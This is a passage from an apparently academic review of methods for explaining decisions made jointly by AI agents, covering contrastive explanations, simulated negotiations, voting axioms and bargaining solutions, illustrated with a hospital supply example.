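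Unanimous votes are harder because there is no minority to examine. Wang, Wang and Yang (2026), in *Unanimously Wrong*, drew eight answers to each MedQA question from a small model with 8 billion weights. All eight agreed on 59% of the questions, and 13.4% of these unanimous answers were wrong. Wang and colleagues expected the reasons behind a wrong answer to diverge, because a model that has learned the answer can cite the same mechanism each time, while one that has a misconception must make up a justification. They therefore checked whether the conclusions of the eight rationales supported one another. This check ranked a correct answer above a wrong one only 58.7% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

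Different reasons were a good sign in content moderation and a slightly bad one in medicine. These results are compatible because a comment can deserve removal both for being cruel and for breaking the law, but atropine doesn't speed up the heart through three incompatible mechanisms. A contract for syringes is more like the comment, since the ward and finance can have different reasons without either being wrong. Similar reasons don't guarantee a correct decision either. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) uses the term "confabulation consensus" for agents that reach the same wrong answer by similar reasoning, which can happen because they learned from the same data.

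Wang and colleagues got a clearer signal by challenging the agreement. They retrieved documents containing evidence against the unanimous answer, gave them to the model, and had it answer eight more times. Across three sets of medical questions, the majority abandoned a wrong answer in 14.0 to 26.5% of cases and a correct one in 3.3 to 5.5%. An answer that changes under this test deserves a doctor's attention, but roughly three quarters or more of the wrong answers did not change.

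## Why this outcome and not another: explanations by comparison

Agents with no common reason for a decision may still be able to show the disadvantages a different decision would have had. Researchers have built several methods that produce such contrastive explanations for joint decisions.

### The alternative in the question

Philosophers call the outcome that occurred the fact, and the outcome the questioner expected the foil. According to Miller's review *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), most researchers in this area hold that every why-question has a foil, even if nobody mentions it. Whether an answer is good depends on the foil. If Elizabeth opens a door, "because she was hot" explains why she didn't leave it closed, but not why she didn't turn on the air conditioning instead, since the heat was just as much a reason to do that. Similarly, "the new contract costs finance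 less" is a good answer for a pharmacist who expected the hospital to keep its present supplier, but not for one who expected it to choose a third supplier with even lower prices.

A comparison also needs less information than a full explanation. Miller describes a program that sorts pictures of insects and spiders. It can explain why it labelled one animal a beetle and not a spider by citing the animal's six legs. Bees and flies also have six legs, so a full explanation would have to cover eyes, wings and stings as well. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (Winikoff, 2026) shows the same reduction for single agents that run on explicit beliefs, goals and plans. In its example, an agent fetches its staff card to get coffee from the kitchen. The full explanation has six parts, including that a colleague with a coffee machine was out of her office. Explaining why the agent didn't borrow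 someone else's card takes only two: its own card was available, and it preferred to use that one.

People seem to ask about alternatives. Krarup, Krivic and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions*, showed 15 people three computer-generated plans and collected 168 questions. They classed 89.9% of these as contrastive, which may be slightly too high, because 75 of the questions only asked why the plan included some action, and the only foil was leaving it out. Miller cites an argument by the philosopher Peter Lipton that answering such a question means giving all the causes, in which case the foil doesn't reduce how much has to be explained. The other 76 contrastive questions asked about a more specific alternative, such as a different action or a different time.

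Not everyone accepts that all why-questions are comparisons. *Contrastive Explanation* (2018) mentions Temple's objection that "Why P rather than Q?" only asks why P happened and Q did not. Even if that is right, the person answering can still use the foil to decide which causes to leave out. Van Bouwel and Weber, whose work Miller also reviews, think that people ask plain questions out of curiosity and contrastive ones when something surprises them. They also distinguish comparing two outcomes for one person ("Why do I teach until 4 and not until 2?") from comparing two people under one outcome ("Why do I teach until 4 while Alice finishes at noon?"), and both comparisons matter for joint decisions. The methods below compare outcomes, so none directly answers the question about Alice, which may well be the one that causes resentment.

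Winikoff's tests with people are a further reason for caution. They showed some evidence that people preferred contrastive answers and trusted the agent more after reading them. But they showed no clear benefit of giving an explanation over giving none, and in some situations a full explanation did worse than none.

### Changing one choice and adding up the cost

In the distributed constraint optimisation problem that Rachmut and colleagues use as their example, the cheapest choices for the three agents are 1, 1 and 0. Suppose a user asks the first agent why it chose 1 instead of 0. The answer comes from the constraints, or cost tables, that it shares with the other two:

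| Constraint | First agent keeps 1 | First agent switches to 0 |
|---|---|---|
| With the second agent | 1 | 2 |
| With the third agent | 1 | 3 |
| Total for the first agent's constraints | 2 | 5 |

The agent can answer that keeping the value 1 has a cost of 2 and switching to 0 would have a cost of 5, and it can name the two constraints responsible. It leaves out the constraint between the second and third agents because its cost is the same either way.

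In general, a question names some variables, their present values σ_Q and the values the user suggests, σ̂_Q. The explanation lists the constraints that involve those variables and compares their total cost before the change, F(σ_Q), with their total cost after it, F(σ̂_Q), while every other variable keeps its value. It may omit some constraints on the σ̂_Q side. Rachmut and colleagues call the explanation valid if

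F(σ_Q) ≤ F(σ̂_Q).

Whether a valid explanation exists depends on how good the agents' solution is. A solution is k-optimal if it cannot be improved by changing k or fewer variables. Rachmut and colleagues prove that a valid explanation exists if the solution is k-optimal and the question covers at most k variables. If the values suggested in the question gave a better solution, changing at most k variables would improve the original, so it would not be k-optimal.

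The number of variables a question covers matters. Suppose the ward and the pharmacy each choose a day to handle deliveries. The cost is 4 if both choose Monday, 1 if both choose Thursday, and 10 if they choose different days. Both are now on Monday. This is 1-optimal, because either office would raise the cost from 4 to 10 by moving alone. The pharmacy's agent can therefore give a valid explanation for staying on Monday, even though the cost would fall to 1 if both offices moved to Thursday. Only a question about both offices' days would reveal this, because there is no valid explanation for keeping both on Monday.

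If the user's suggested values still score better than the agents' choice after the agents have counted every relevant constraint, the agents have no explanation to give. The user has found a better outcome by the agents' own figures, and the agents should reopen the decision.

Since no agent sees all the constraints, the agents have to collect them. Rachmut and colleagues' algorithm for this, called CEDAR, works as follows:

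1. The agent that receives the question looks up its own constraints on the variables concerned and works out their costs under the present and the suggested values.
2. It asks every other agent that owns one of those variables to do the same.
3. The other agents send back their constraints and costs.
4. The first agent adds up both sides and returns the two lists with their totals.

An improved version finds the shortest valid explanation. It sorts the constraints for the suggested values from highest cost to lowest and adds them one at a time until their total reaches the cost of the present values. In the example, the constraint with the third agent alone costs 3, which already exceeds 2, so the agent can stop there and say that switching would cost "at least 3". This works as long as costs can't be negative, because the omitted constraints then can't lower the total. A faster variant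 sends requests to only some of the agents and contacts more if the total is still too low.

Rachmut and colleagues tested CEDAR on random problems and on meeting schedules with up to 50 agents. Existing solvers couldn't find optimal schedules for 20 agents or more, so the larger tests used 1-optimal ones. CEDAR always explained these successfully when the question suggested random alternatives. Questions that suggested the best available alternative for the variables concerned were harder. With 10 agents, CEDAR answered all such questions about one variable but only 78 to 86% of those about three to nine variables. In the rest, the suggested alternative was better than the schedule. In separate runs with five variables per question, the success rate rose from 87% with 10 agents to 99 or 100% with 30 or more.

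They also recruited 130 people, of whom 127 passed the attention checks, to compare short and long explanations of one schedule. Participants imagined attending two meetings with Bob, while Charlie and David each attended one. Everyone had rated each time from 1 (very good) to 7 (very bad). The proposed schedule had a total of 10, and each explanation listed enough of an earlier schedule's ratings to show that its total was at least 11. When one explanation used two ratings and the other three, 64.1% of participants found the shorter one easier to understand. When the longer one used four ratings, 81.0% found the shorter one easier, and 77.8% said they would choose it to explain the schedule to someone else.

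These results show which explanation people found easier, but the study didn't test what they understood. A short explanation can mislead people about how close the decision was. Together, the explanations in the study contain all six ratings for the earlier schedule, which add up to 22. A participant who read only that the total was "at least 11" could easily conclude that her suggestion had lost by a single point, when it had lost by 12. The agents could correct this by adding one number, the full total, to the short explanation.

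### Replaying a negotiation that might have happened

Adding up costs is a natural way to explain a decision that minimises the total cost, but people who share out work often care more about whether another division would have been better for them. *Why Didn't You Allocate This Task to Them?* (Zahedi, Sengupta and Kambhampati, 2024) presents AITA, a program that divides tasks among people and answers objections with a simulated negotiation. AITA has information about what each task costs each person and how each division of the tasks affects the team's performance.

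AITA chooses a division by simulating a negotiation. It makes the first offer, which everyone else accepts or rejects. After a rejection, the next person in turn offers whichever remaining division has the lowest cost for her. A discount factor accounts for the delay. AITA works backwards from the last possible offer, calculating at each step whether each person would do better to accept or reject. The result is a subgame perfect equilibrium, which means that no one can lower her own cost at any point by acting differently while the others keep to their strategies.

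The paper's example has five tasks and two people, here called Dana and Eli, so there are 32 possible divisions. AITA gives tasks 1, 3 and 4 to Dana and tasks 2 and 5 to Eli. Eli thinks that task 5 is as much work as the other four together, and he asks why he can't do only that one. AITA starts a new simulation from his suggestion, using the true costs, and describes what would follow:

1. Eli's proposal would meet with a rejection.
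2. AITA would offer him tasks 4 and 5, and this offer would fail too.
3. Dana would propose that he take tasks 2, 4 and 5, and everyone would have to accept.

Eli would get task 4 on top of the two tasks he already has, so he does better under AITA's original division. The offers and replies form a negotiation tree, and AITA can present the relevant part as a diagram or in words.

Eli objects because he knows his own costs but can only guess Dana's, and because he can't think through all 32 divisions. Zahedi and colleagues assume in their experiments that people consider only divisions that move a single task, which leaves Eli five to consider. In their simulations with 32 divisions, no explanation was longer than eight steps. Explanations were longer when people underestimated their colleagues' costs and shorter when they knew more of those costs. People who overestimated their colleagues'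 costs had less to object to.

Zahedi and colleagues argue that AITA can answer every objection of this kind, because if Eli's suggestion led to a division that was better for him and acceptable to everyone, AITA would already have chosen it. The published proof is only a sketch, and it seems to skip a step. AITA makes the first offer in the original bargaining, but in the explanation Eli makes it and the original division is no longer available. Either change could strengthen his position, so it isn't obvious that he can never get a better division.

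In user studies of AITA, 38 students imagined dividing the work for a restaurant meal and a class project, and 40 graduate students did the same for a research paper. Most participants judged AITA's division fair: 84.2% for the meal, 86.4% for the class project and 55% for the paper. "Fair" meant acceptable to the participant, and nobody had to do the work.

Participants who objected in the meal and class project scenarios compared three explanations. One showed the negotiation tree, one listed everybody's costs for every division, and one merely stated that the others wouldn't accept the participant's suggestion and that it wouldn't ensure good performance. They found the tree the most convincing and the bare statement the least, with no significant difference in how understandable the three were. Since so few people had objected, the reported statistics imply only about nine raters. An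 earlier version of the paper, *Why didn't you allocate this task to them?* (2020), gives the average ratings out of 5:

| Scenario | Explanation | Understandable | Convincing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meal (3 tasks) | Bare statement | 4.5 | 2.33 |
| Meal (3 tasks) | All costs | 4.3 | 4 |
| Meal (3 tasks) | Negotiation tree | 4.5 | 4 |
| Class project (5 tasks) | Bare statement | 4.4 | 2.8 |
| Class project (5 tasks) | All costs | 4.2 | 3.4 |
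| Class project (5 tasks) | Negotiation tree | 3.8 | 4.4 |

For the meal, which had only three tasks, the full list of costs was as convincing as the tree. For the class project, the tree was more convincing, although it had the lowest average rating for being understandable. People may tend to believe an argument that looks thorough even when they find it harder to follow. In the research paper scenario, participants saw only the tree and rated it understandable and moderately convincing.

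### Solving the problem again with the request granted

CEDAR keeps everyone else's choices fixed, which can make a request look worse than it is. Suppose that in the delivery example, the penalty for both offices choosing Thursday were 5 instead of 1. Monday, with a penalty of 4, would then be the best day. If the pharmacy asks why it can't have Thursday, CEDAR leaves the ward on Monday and compares 4 with 10. But the ward could also move to Thursday, and the penalty would then rise by only one point.

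*Contrastive Explanations of Centralized Multi-agent Optimization Solutions* (Zehtabi, Pozanco and colleagues, 2023) presents CMAoE, a method for problems that one central program solves on behalf of many people. CMAoE adds the user's request to the problem as a fixed requirement, solves the problem again while letting other people's outcomes change, and reports the differences between the two solutions. In the paper's example, several people share a storage room with limited space, and Alice asks why her bed isn't in it. Storing her bed would mean removing Bob's. Alice values hers at 2 and Bob values his at 4, so the short answer is that granting her request would lower the total value by 2 points. The full answer also states who would gain and who would lose.

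The new solution might rearrange everything, which would make for a very long explanation. The program therefore looks for the solution with the highest value of

α × quality − β × number of changes,

where the weights α and β determine which of the two matters more. In the delivery example, a program that puts quality first moves both offices to Thursday at a cost of 5. If it puts few changes first, it moves only the pharmacy and arrives at 10 again. Zehtabi and colleagues compared the two settings on 100 questions in each of four kinds of problem. The settings gave the same quality and the same number of changes for 67 questions about storage, but for only 9 about delivery routes. The price that a user hears can thus depend on a setting she has never heard of, and an honest explanation would mention it.

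In a test of the explanations, 207 computer science students received deliberately unfavourable outcomes. They rated their satisfaction and their wish to complain from 1 to 5, before and after reading an explanation. In the storage problem, average satisfaction rose from 1.52 to 2.77 after the full explanation, 2.20 after the short one, and 1.58 after the sentence "Sorry, this is what the algorithm generated". The wish to complain fell from 4.32 to 2.97 with the full explanation. These students were more satisfied with fuller explanations, while participants in Rachmut and colleagues' study preferred shorter ones. The results are compatible, because the added detail here showed who would gain or lose, whereas the longer explanations of the meeting schedule added more figures to support the same conclusion.

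A second study with 40 participants compared CMAoE's explanations with ones that told the user what she could have entered differently to get the outcome she wanted. Participants were less inclined to complain after CMAoE's explanations for storage (3.05 against 3.81), but about equally inclined for wedding seating plans (2.59 against 2.60).

Less complaining is a questionable measure of an explanation. Some complaints are justified, and an explanation does harm if it leads people to drop those. None of the students was given a mistaken outcome to find. CMAoE also assumes that some solution satisfies the request. If Bob asked to finish teaching before 4 in the room he shares with Alice, the correct answer would be that this is impossible, and there would be no second solution to compare.

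### Players who may be lying

AITA's design leaves out deception, and CEDAR relies on agents to report their true costs. Agents with partly opposed interests may have good reason to mislead each other. Orner, Maksimov and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Decisions of Agents in Mixed-Motive Games*, use simulation to get around this. They fix the action that needs explaining, let all the agents play on from there many times, and report three things:

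- the average payoff that each player can expect after the action;
- the most likely actions of the other players;
- for each pair of players, the correlation between their payoffs across simulations that don't fix the action. A positive correlation suggests common interests and a negative one suggests conflict.

The main test was Diplomacy, a board game in which seven powers compete for Europe and players need allies they may later betray. The test used the version in which players can't talk, so they had to signal their intentions through their moves. Of 26 recruited players, 23 passed the checks. After seeing all three kinds of information, players became more willing to choose the better of two strategies in 65% of cases.

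Lies matter more in Orner and colleagues' second game, in which three GPT-4 agents play suspects in a robbery. The agents send one another private messages, then each declares the others innocent or guilty. Their instructions make one a deceitful con artist, one a trusting "simple person" and one a politician who is selfish but fairly honest. The researchers compared a friendly and a hostile message from the politician to the simple person. After the friendly message, the expected sentences were 5 years for the politician, 2 for the simple person and 17 for the con artist. After the hostile one, they were 14, 18 and 0 years, in the same order. Comparing these figures explains why the politician should be friendly, without relying on anything the agents claim about their motives.

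When 33 people saw explanations of this kind, they moved towards the message with the higher expected payoff in 73% of cases. This shows that the explanations are persuasive, but it is weaker evidence that they are right, because the same simulations determined which message counted as better. Forecasts of what language-model agents will do can also be wrong. Orner and colleagues had the model always pick its most probable next word to find the most likely course of a game. In one case this predicted 20 years each for the politician and the simple person and none for the con artist, an outcome that never occurred when the agents played with their usual degree of randomness.

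### Missing costs, imagined bargaining and unfair totals

CEDAR, AITA and CMAoE all need numbers for how much each outcome matters to each person, and agents that argue in plain text usually don't have them. In *CalBench* (2026), language-model agents schedule meetings around private calendars. The test defines the costs, and a program with access to every calendar computes the lowest possible cost, so researchers can compare the agents' result with it. A real office has no such program. *Let's Have a Conversation* (2026) points out that people who make decisions express their preferences in ordinary language and may not know them all at the start. A language model could convert the ward's messages into points, and CEDAR could then run on the result. The explanation would look exact, but it would carry over any error in the conversion.

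Orner and colleagues' method avoids part of this problem because it needs only the agents and a way to score final outcomes. However, a comparison of payoffs may have nothing to do with why an agent acted. In one of their experiments, they had GPT-4 agents choose between two messages, one with a higher expected payoff, and varied the order of the messages. Without an explanation of the payoffs, the agents chose whichever message came first in 291 of 300 trials. In the 141 trials where this was the better message, an explanation based on payoffs would have been correct about its merits but wrong about why the agent sent it. Once the agents could read the payoffs, they chose the better message in 275 of 300 trials, so the same explanation would have been much closer to the cause.

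The negotiation tree raises a similar problem. It is reasonably faithful for AITA's own decisions, because AITA chooses by simulating bargaining among people who calculate perfectly. It could be unfaithful for agents that had actually negotiated. Suppose the pharmacy's agent accepted poor terms, and a program then built a tree from the three offices' costs and found that holding out would have left the pharmacy worse off. That might justify the terms, but it might not explain why the agent accepted them. In Liang and Xu's experiments, the agents' patience and the model they ran on strongly influenced the terms. If the pharmacy's agent gave in because its instructions made it impatient, the tree would describe a negotiation that never took place and omit the actual reason for the deal.

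Even with exact scores and a faithful comparison, a lower total doesn't show that an outcome is fair. In Rachmut and colleagues' scheduling study, the participant bears 6 of the 10 inconvenience points in the proposed schedule, while Bob, Charlie and David share the other 4. The comparison proves that her alternative, which would also leave her with 6 points, is worse overall, but it doesn't explain why most of the inconvenience falls on her. It also reveals how Bob feels about noon meetings, which he might have preferred to keep private.

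The total also depends on how the agents weigh one person's burden against another's. The hospital's agents signed because signing carried a total burden of 7 points, compared with 9 for keeping the present supplier. If the pharmacy's points counted double, the totals would be 11 for signing and 10 for keeping the supplier, and the same method would produce an equally valid explanation for the opposite decision. Comparing totals cannot settle whether an hour of the pharmacist's work should count as much as the money finance saves. The hospital would need a principle for weighing the offices' burdens that the pharmacist has reason to accept.

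## Justifying an outcome by principles the parties accept

One way to avoid weighing one office's points against another's is to start from principles that all the offices accept, then show that only one outcome is compatible with them. Researchers in social choice theory, the mathematical study of how groups turn individual preferences into decisions, call such principles axioms. An axiom is a condition on a voting rule, which is any procedure that takes everyone's rankings of the options (the preference profile) and returns one winner or several tied ones. Researchers have mostly used axioms to compare rules, but axioms can also support the result of a single vote.

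### An argument that names no voting rule

Suppose the hospital's agents have a third option, a three-month trial of the new syringes, and rank the options like this:

| Rank | Ward | Finance | Pharmacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | New supplier | New supplier | Present supplier |
| 2 | Trial | Trial | Trial |
| 3 | Present supplier | Present supplier | New supplier |

Cailloux and Endriss (2016), in *Arguing about Voting Rules*, use a profile of this shape to show that the winner depends on the rule. The Borda rule gives each option two points for a first place and one for a second, so the new supplier wins with 4 points, against 3 for the trial and 2 for the present supplier. The veto rule picks the option with the fewest last places, which is the trial. If the hospital tells the pharmacist that its agents followed the Borda rule, she can ask why they didn't follow the veto rule.

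Cailloux and Endriss instead argue for the winner in small steps:

1. If only the ward voted, its first choice, the new supplier, should win.
2. If only finance and the pharmacy voted, their rankings would be exact opposites, so all three options should tie.
3. If two separate groups of voters have winners in common, those options should win when the groups vote together. The new supplier is the only option that wins in both groups, so it should win overall.

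A pharmacist who dislikes the result can see which step she has to reject. She would probably reject the second, because neither finance nor the pharmacy ranks the trial last, and she may think that a compromise should beat two extremes. Cailloux and Endriss imagine a program that asks the user to accept each step and tries a different argument if she objects. The algorithm they built can produce a proof for any profile, but only for the outcome of the Borda rule.

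Boixel and Endriss (2020), in *Automated Justification of Collective Decisions via Constraint Solving*, removed that restriction. Their method works with any list of axioms, and they illustrate it with seven:

- Anonymity: it makes no difference which agent holds which ranking.
- Neutrality: if two options swap places in every ranking, they also swap places in the result.
- Pareto principle: an option cannot win if every voter prefers the same other option to it.
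- Condorcet principle: if a majority prefers one option to each of the others in one-to-one comparisons, that option (the Condorcet winner) wins alone.
- Reinforcement: if two separate groups have winners in common, exactly those options win when the groups vote together.
- Cancellation: if every one-to-one comparison is a tie, all options win.
- Faithfulness: if only one agent votes, its first choice wins alone.

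The argument for the new supplier uses faithfulness, cancellation and reinforcement, in that order, but other profiles need other axioms. Suppose three agents rank three options as *a, b, c*; *a, c, b*; and *b, a, c*. If only the first and third agents voted, *c* could not win because both prefer *a* to it. Swapping these two agents and also swapping the names of *a* and *b* leaves their rankings unchanged, so *a* and *b* must tie by anonymity and neutrality. The second agent, voting alone, would elect *a*. By reinforcement, *a* wins when all three vote.

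In Boixel and Endriss's definition, a justification consists of a normative basis (the general axioms) and an explanation (particular applications of those axioms). The applications must force the outcome, and none of them may be superfluous. The axioms must come from a list that the audience accepts, and at least one voting rule must satisfy all the axioms in the basis. Without the last condition, someone could choose contradictory axioms and justify any outcome.

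### Finding the argument by computer

People can check the argument for the new supplier easily, but finding such an argument is hard. Boixel and Endriss turn the search into a type of problem that existing software can solve:

1. The program creates a variable for every possible profile, including those in which only some of the agents vote. With three agents and three options, there are 342. The value of each variable is the set of winners for that profile.
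2. It turns every application of every axiom into a constraint on these variables.
3. It adds the constraint that the actual profile does *not* produce the outcome in question.
4. If values exist that satisfy all the constraints, the axioms do not force the outcome, and there is no justification.
5. If the constraints contradict each other, the program looks for a minimal unsatisfiable subset. This is a contradictory set of constraints that becomes consistent if any one of them is removed. The axiom applications in this set form the explanation.
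6. The program checks that some voting rule satisfies all the axioms it has used.

The software searches for a proof by contradiction. Finding all the minimal justifications for one outcome with three agents and three options took between 5 and 30 minutes. The number of profiles grows quickly, reaching about 153 billion with eight voters and four options. Nardi, Boixel and Endriss (2022), in *A Graph-Based Algorithm for the Automated Justification of Collective Decisions*, developed an algorithm efficient enough for decisions of practical interest and ran it on 180 elections with four candidates and five to eight voters. Endriss (2022), in *Automated justification of collective decisions*, announced a public website where people can try the approach on small examples.

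The method seems to give sensible answers on small problems. Three agents can rank three options in 216 ways, and 204 of these profiles have a Condorcet winner. Boixel and Endriss's program could justify that winner in one step with the Condorcet principle, and for 168 of them it could also do so without that principle. In the remaining 12 of the 216 profiles, majority preferences form a cycle (*a* beats *b*, *b* beats *c*, and *c* beats *a*), and the program could justify only a three-way tie. This is reassuring because no option has a better claim than the others.

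### How long the argument has to be

An argument of three steps is easy to follow, but Cailloux and Endriss's example of a Borda proof has 16 steps for two voters and four options. In *Explainable Voting*, Peters, Procaccia and colleagues proved that explaining a Borda result takes at most on the order of *m*² steps, where *m* is the number of options, regardless of the number of voters. Their explanation for 3,352 ballots from the 2009 mayoral election in Burlington, Vermont, with four candidates, is barely longer than one for eight voters.

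The Borda result depends only on the margins in the one-to-one comparisons, and *m* options have *m*(*m* − 1)/2 such margins. The proof builds the actual margins from simple elections with obvious winners, such as two opposite rankings. Peters and colleagues also proved that, under the axioms they use, almost no profile has a substantially shorter explanation. This is because each type of simple election supplies only one combination of margins, and a typical profile needs about as many combinations as there are margins.

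Four options have 6 margins, but 300 options have 44,850. Peters and colleagues conclude that explanations of this kind suit a choice of restaurant or a shortlist of papers, but not a system that uses the Borda rule to choose among hundreds of charities for each food donation. Under plurality voting (most first places wins) and approval voting, the length of the explanation only has to grow in proportion to the number of options. Agents ranking a handful of suppliers could therefore justify a Borda result this way, but agents choosing among hundreds of price and quantity combinations would need a different rule or a much shorter list.

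Even short proofs can rely on strange steps. The Burlington explanation compares the actual ballots, copied four times, with an invented election that has the same margins. Boixel and Endriss excluded hypothetical extra voters because people might not find such arguments convincing. In 18 of their 216 profiles, the Borda rule declares a tie between two options that their program could not justify without them.

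### Budgets, payments and leftover money

Agents often have to choose several things at once, such as which suggestions from a discussion to pursue. In *Explanation Systems for Approval-Based Multiwinner Voting*, Boehmer, Kreisel and Peters (2026) call any such selection a committee. Each voter approves as many candidates as she likes. Their method takes the approvals and an already chosen committee, and works out how much influence each voter can be seen as having had.

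It does this with imaginary money. Every selected candidate costs 1, and voters pay only for selected candidates they approve. If *p*(*i, c*) is what voter *i* pays for candidate *c*, and *r*ᵢ is the money she has left over (her residual), then her budget is

*b*ᵢ = *r*ᵢ + Σ *p*(*i, c*), summed over the selected candidates.

A voter's budget represents her influence, her payments show where she used it, and the residual is what she didn't use. The supporters of an unselected candidate may have at most 1 left over between them, since otherwise they could have bought that candidate. Boehmer and colleagues call a price system that meets this condition residual-stable.

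One of their examples has three voters and two candidates. Here the voters are the hospital's offices, and the candidates are a night porter and a label printer. The ward approves only the porter, finance approves only the printer, and the pharmacy approves both. The hospital buys the printer. Two possible price systems are:

| Office | Payment (A) | Residual (A) | Payment (B) | Residual (B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
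| Ward | 0 | 2/3 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Pharmacy | 2/3 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Finance | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 0 |

Both systems are residual-stable and give every office the same budget, but system A is misleading. The pharmacy would have been happy with either purchase, yet it pays twice as much for the printer as finance, which wanted only the printer. Boehmer and colleagues therefore add a stricter test called 1-stability. For any unselected candidate and any selected one, they add the residuals of voters who approve only the unselected candidate to the payments for the selected candidate by voters who approve both. The sum may not exceed 1. It is 2/3 + 2/3 = 4/3 in system A, which therefore fails, and exactly 1 in system B.

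The hospital can now tell the ward that it had as much influence as the other offices. The ward's half was not enough to buy the porter, and the pharmacy had spent its half on the printer.

The same test can reveal unequal influence. Suppose that, of six voters, three approve candidate X, which wins, and five approve candidate Y, including two of X's supporters. No price system with equal budgets passes the stricter test. If X's supporters each pay a third of X's price, the three voters who approve only Y can have at most a third of that price between them. This matches the intuition that X's supporters must have had more say, since Y was more popular but lost.

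Many price systems can fit the same committee, so the rule for choosing one matters. Splitting each candidate's cost equally among its supporters is simple but can exaggerate the influence of voters who approve every candidate. In one five-voter example, the voter who approves all the candidates gets a budget of 4/3, and the others get at most 7/6. Boehmer and colleagues' preferred rule, Continuous Phragmén, gives all voters money at the same rate. They spend it continuously on selected candidates they approve and save the rest, within limits that keep the result 1-stable. In the same example, this rule produces equal budgets.

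Continuous Phragmén satisfies all of the paper's axioms except monotonicity, which requires that a voter's budget not rise in relative terms when she withdraws her approval of a selected candidate. Boehmer and colleagues prove that no explanation rule can satisfy monotonicity together with three of their other axioms. A voter will therefore sometimes appear more influential because she supported fewer of the winners, and readers should not treat small differences between budgets as exact measurements.

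Another limit is that the budgets show how well a committee represents the voters but can't establish that any voter's approval made a difference. The method needs only the approvals and the committee, so the offices would get the same budgets if a manager had bought the printer without looking at anyone's approvals. For the same reason, the method also works when the selection process is secret, and in experiments it could detect unequal influence in the selection.

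### Showing that an option had to lose

The rejected party may care less about the winner's merits than about why she could not have won. Contet, Grandi and Mengin (2026), in *Characterizing Necessary Losers to Explain Tournaments Solutions*, explain a loss by the smallest set of head-to-head results that guarantees it, whatever the other results are. They call an option that must lose given these results a necessary loser.

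Suppose the agents use the Copeland rule, comparing five suppliers in pairs and choosing the one with the most wins. Each supplier takes part in four of the ten comparisons. A supplier that has lost three can win at most one, which leaves at least nine wins for the other four, so one of them must have won more than once. The three defeats fully explain the rejection, and the supplier needn't learn how its competitors did against each other. Another explanation might be that it lost twice, and so can have at most two wins, while a named competitor won three times.

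Contet and colleagues prove that an explanation under the Copeland rule never needs more comparisons than there are options. With 20 suppliers, it needs at most 20 of the 190 pairwise results. This is much shorter than a Borda proof from axioms, but it assumes the Copeland rule. A supplier who thinks a narrow defeat should count for less than a heavy one would still need an argument for the rule.

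### Three deals, each with a good defence

Principles can also justify the result of a negotiation. Suppose the hospital's agent and a supplier's agent can agree on one of three contracts. The scores show how much each side gains. If the talks fail, both sides get 0, and this outcome, (0, 0), is called the disagreement point.

| Contract | Hospital | Supplier | Sum | Product | Smaller gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
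| P | 12 | 2 | **14** | 24 | 2 |
| Q | 8 | 4 | 12 | **32** | 4 |
| R | 5 | 5 | 10 | 25 | **5** |

The largest sum picks P, the largest product picks Q, and the best result for the worse-off side picks R.

Multiplying the gains may look arbitrary, but the mathematician John Nash derived it from four axioms in 1950:

- Efficiency: no other possible deal is better for one side without being worse for the other.
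- Symmetry: if the possible deals and the fallback look the same from both sides, both sides gain the same.
- Scale invariance: changing the units or the zero point of one side's scores does not change which deal is chosen.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: if some deals that were not chosen become unavailable, the choice stays the same.

Nash assumed that the agents can also agree on a lottery between deals. He proved that only one rule then satisfies all four axioms. It selects the deal with the largest value of

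(*u*₁ − *d*₁)(*u*₂ − *d*₂),

where *u*₁ and *u*₂ are the two sides' scores for the deal, and *d*₁ and *d*₂ are their scores if talks fail. For these three contracts, the proof is short enough to serve as a justification:

1. Divide the hospital's scores by 8 and the supplier's by 4. P becomes (1.5, 0.5), Q becomes (1, 1), and R becomes (0.625, 1.25). By scale invariance, this makes no difference to the choice.
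2. Imagine that the agents could choose any two gains that are not negative and add up to at most 2. This includes the three contracts and every lottery between them.
3. These imagined deals look the same from both sides, so symmetry and efficiency require (1, 1).
4. Now remove all the deals that are not really available. Since (1, 1) remains, independence requires the agents to keep it.
5. In the original scores, (1, 1) is contract Q.

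A supplier who wants R must reject at least one of the axioms. Scale invariance is a good candidate because it rules out comparing one side's gain with the other's. If five points mean the same to both parties, R gives them equal gains and leaves the worse-off side with as much as possible. That principle is reasonable, but its result depends on the units. If the supplier's agent reported its gains in units a tenth of the size, the contracts would become P (12, 20), Q (8, 40) and R (5, 50). R would then have the largest sum, P would be best for the worse-off side, and Q would still have the largest product.

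P is strongly defensible if the hospital can compensate the supplier. A payment that costs the hospital 3.5 points and gives the supplier 3.5 would leave the hospital with 8.5 and the supplier with 5.5, which is better for both than Q or R. Without compensation, P is harder to defend to the supplier. It might still be acceptable if the two sides negotiated often and were equally likely to be in the stronger position, since each would gain 7 on average, compared with 6 from Q and 5 from R.

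Independence is open to dispute too. In 1975, Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky replaced it with the principle that a side should not end up worse off when the possible deals improve in its favour. Their solution gives both sides the same fraction of the most they could gain. Here, those maximums are 12 for the hospital and 5 for the supplier, and the solution is a lottery that gives Q nine times in eleven and P otherwise, so each side expects about 73% of its maximum. If P became unavailable, the hospital's maximum would fall to 8 and the solution would shift towards R, while Nash's solution would remain at Q. The mathematics doesn't settle whether it is fair for the hospital to lose anything when a deal it wasn't going to get disappears.

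Suryanarayana and colleagues observe that what people find socially acceptable varies with context, so a problem can have several solutions and users can easily challenge any of them. They want explanations to show what is wrong with the alternatives as well as what is good about the decision. For Q, that would mean telling the supplier that calling R equal depends on comparing the two sides' points.

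### When the justification comes afterwards

The supplier may suspect that its agent accepted Q only because its instructions made it impatient, and that the hospital's lawyer calculated the product of the gains a week later. If the supplier is right, the axioms justify Q without explaining why the agents chose it.

Boixel and Endriss don't claim that a justification must describe what caused the outcome. In one of their scenarios, a society's statutes prescribe a voting rule that many delegates don't understand. The election committee publishes the ballots with a justification based on axioms, which may not be the ones behind the rule. Giving such a justification seems fine as long as the committee doesn't suggest that it used those axioms to decide.

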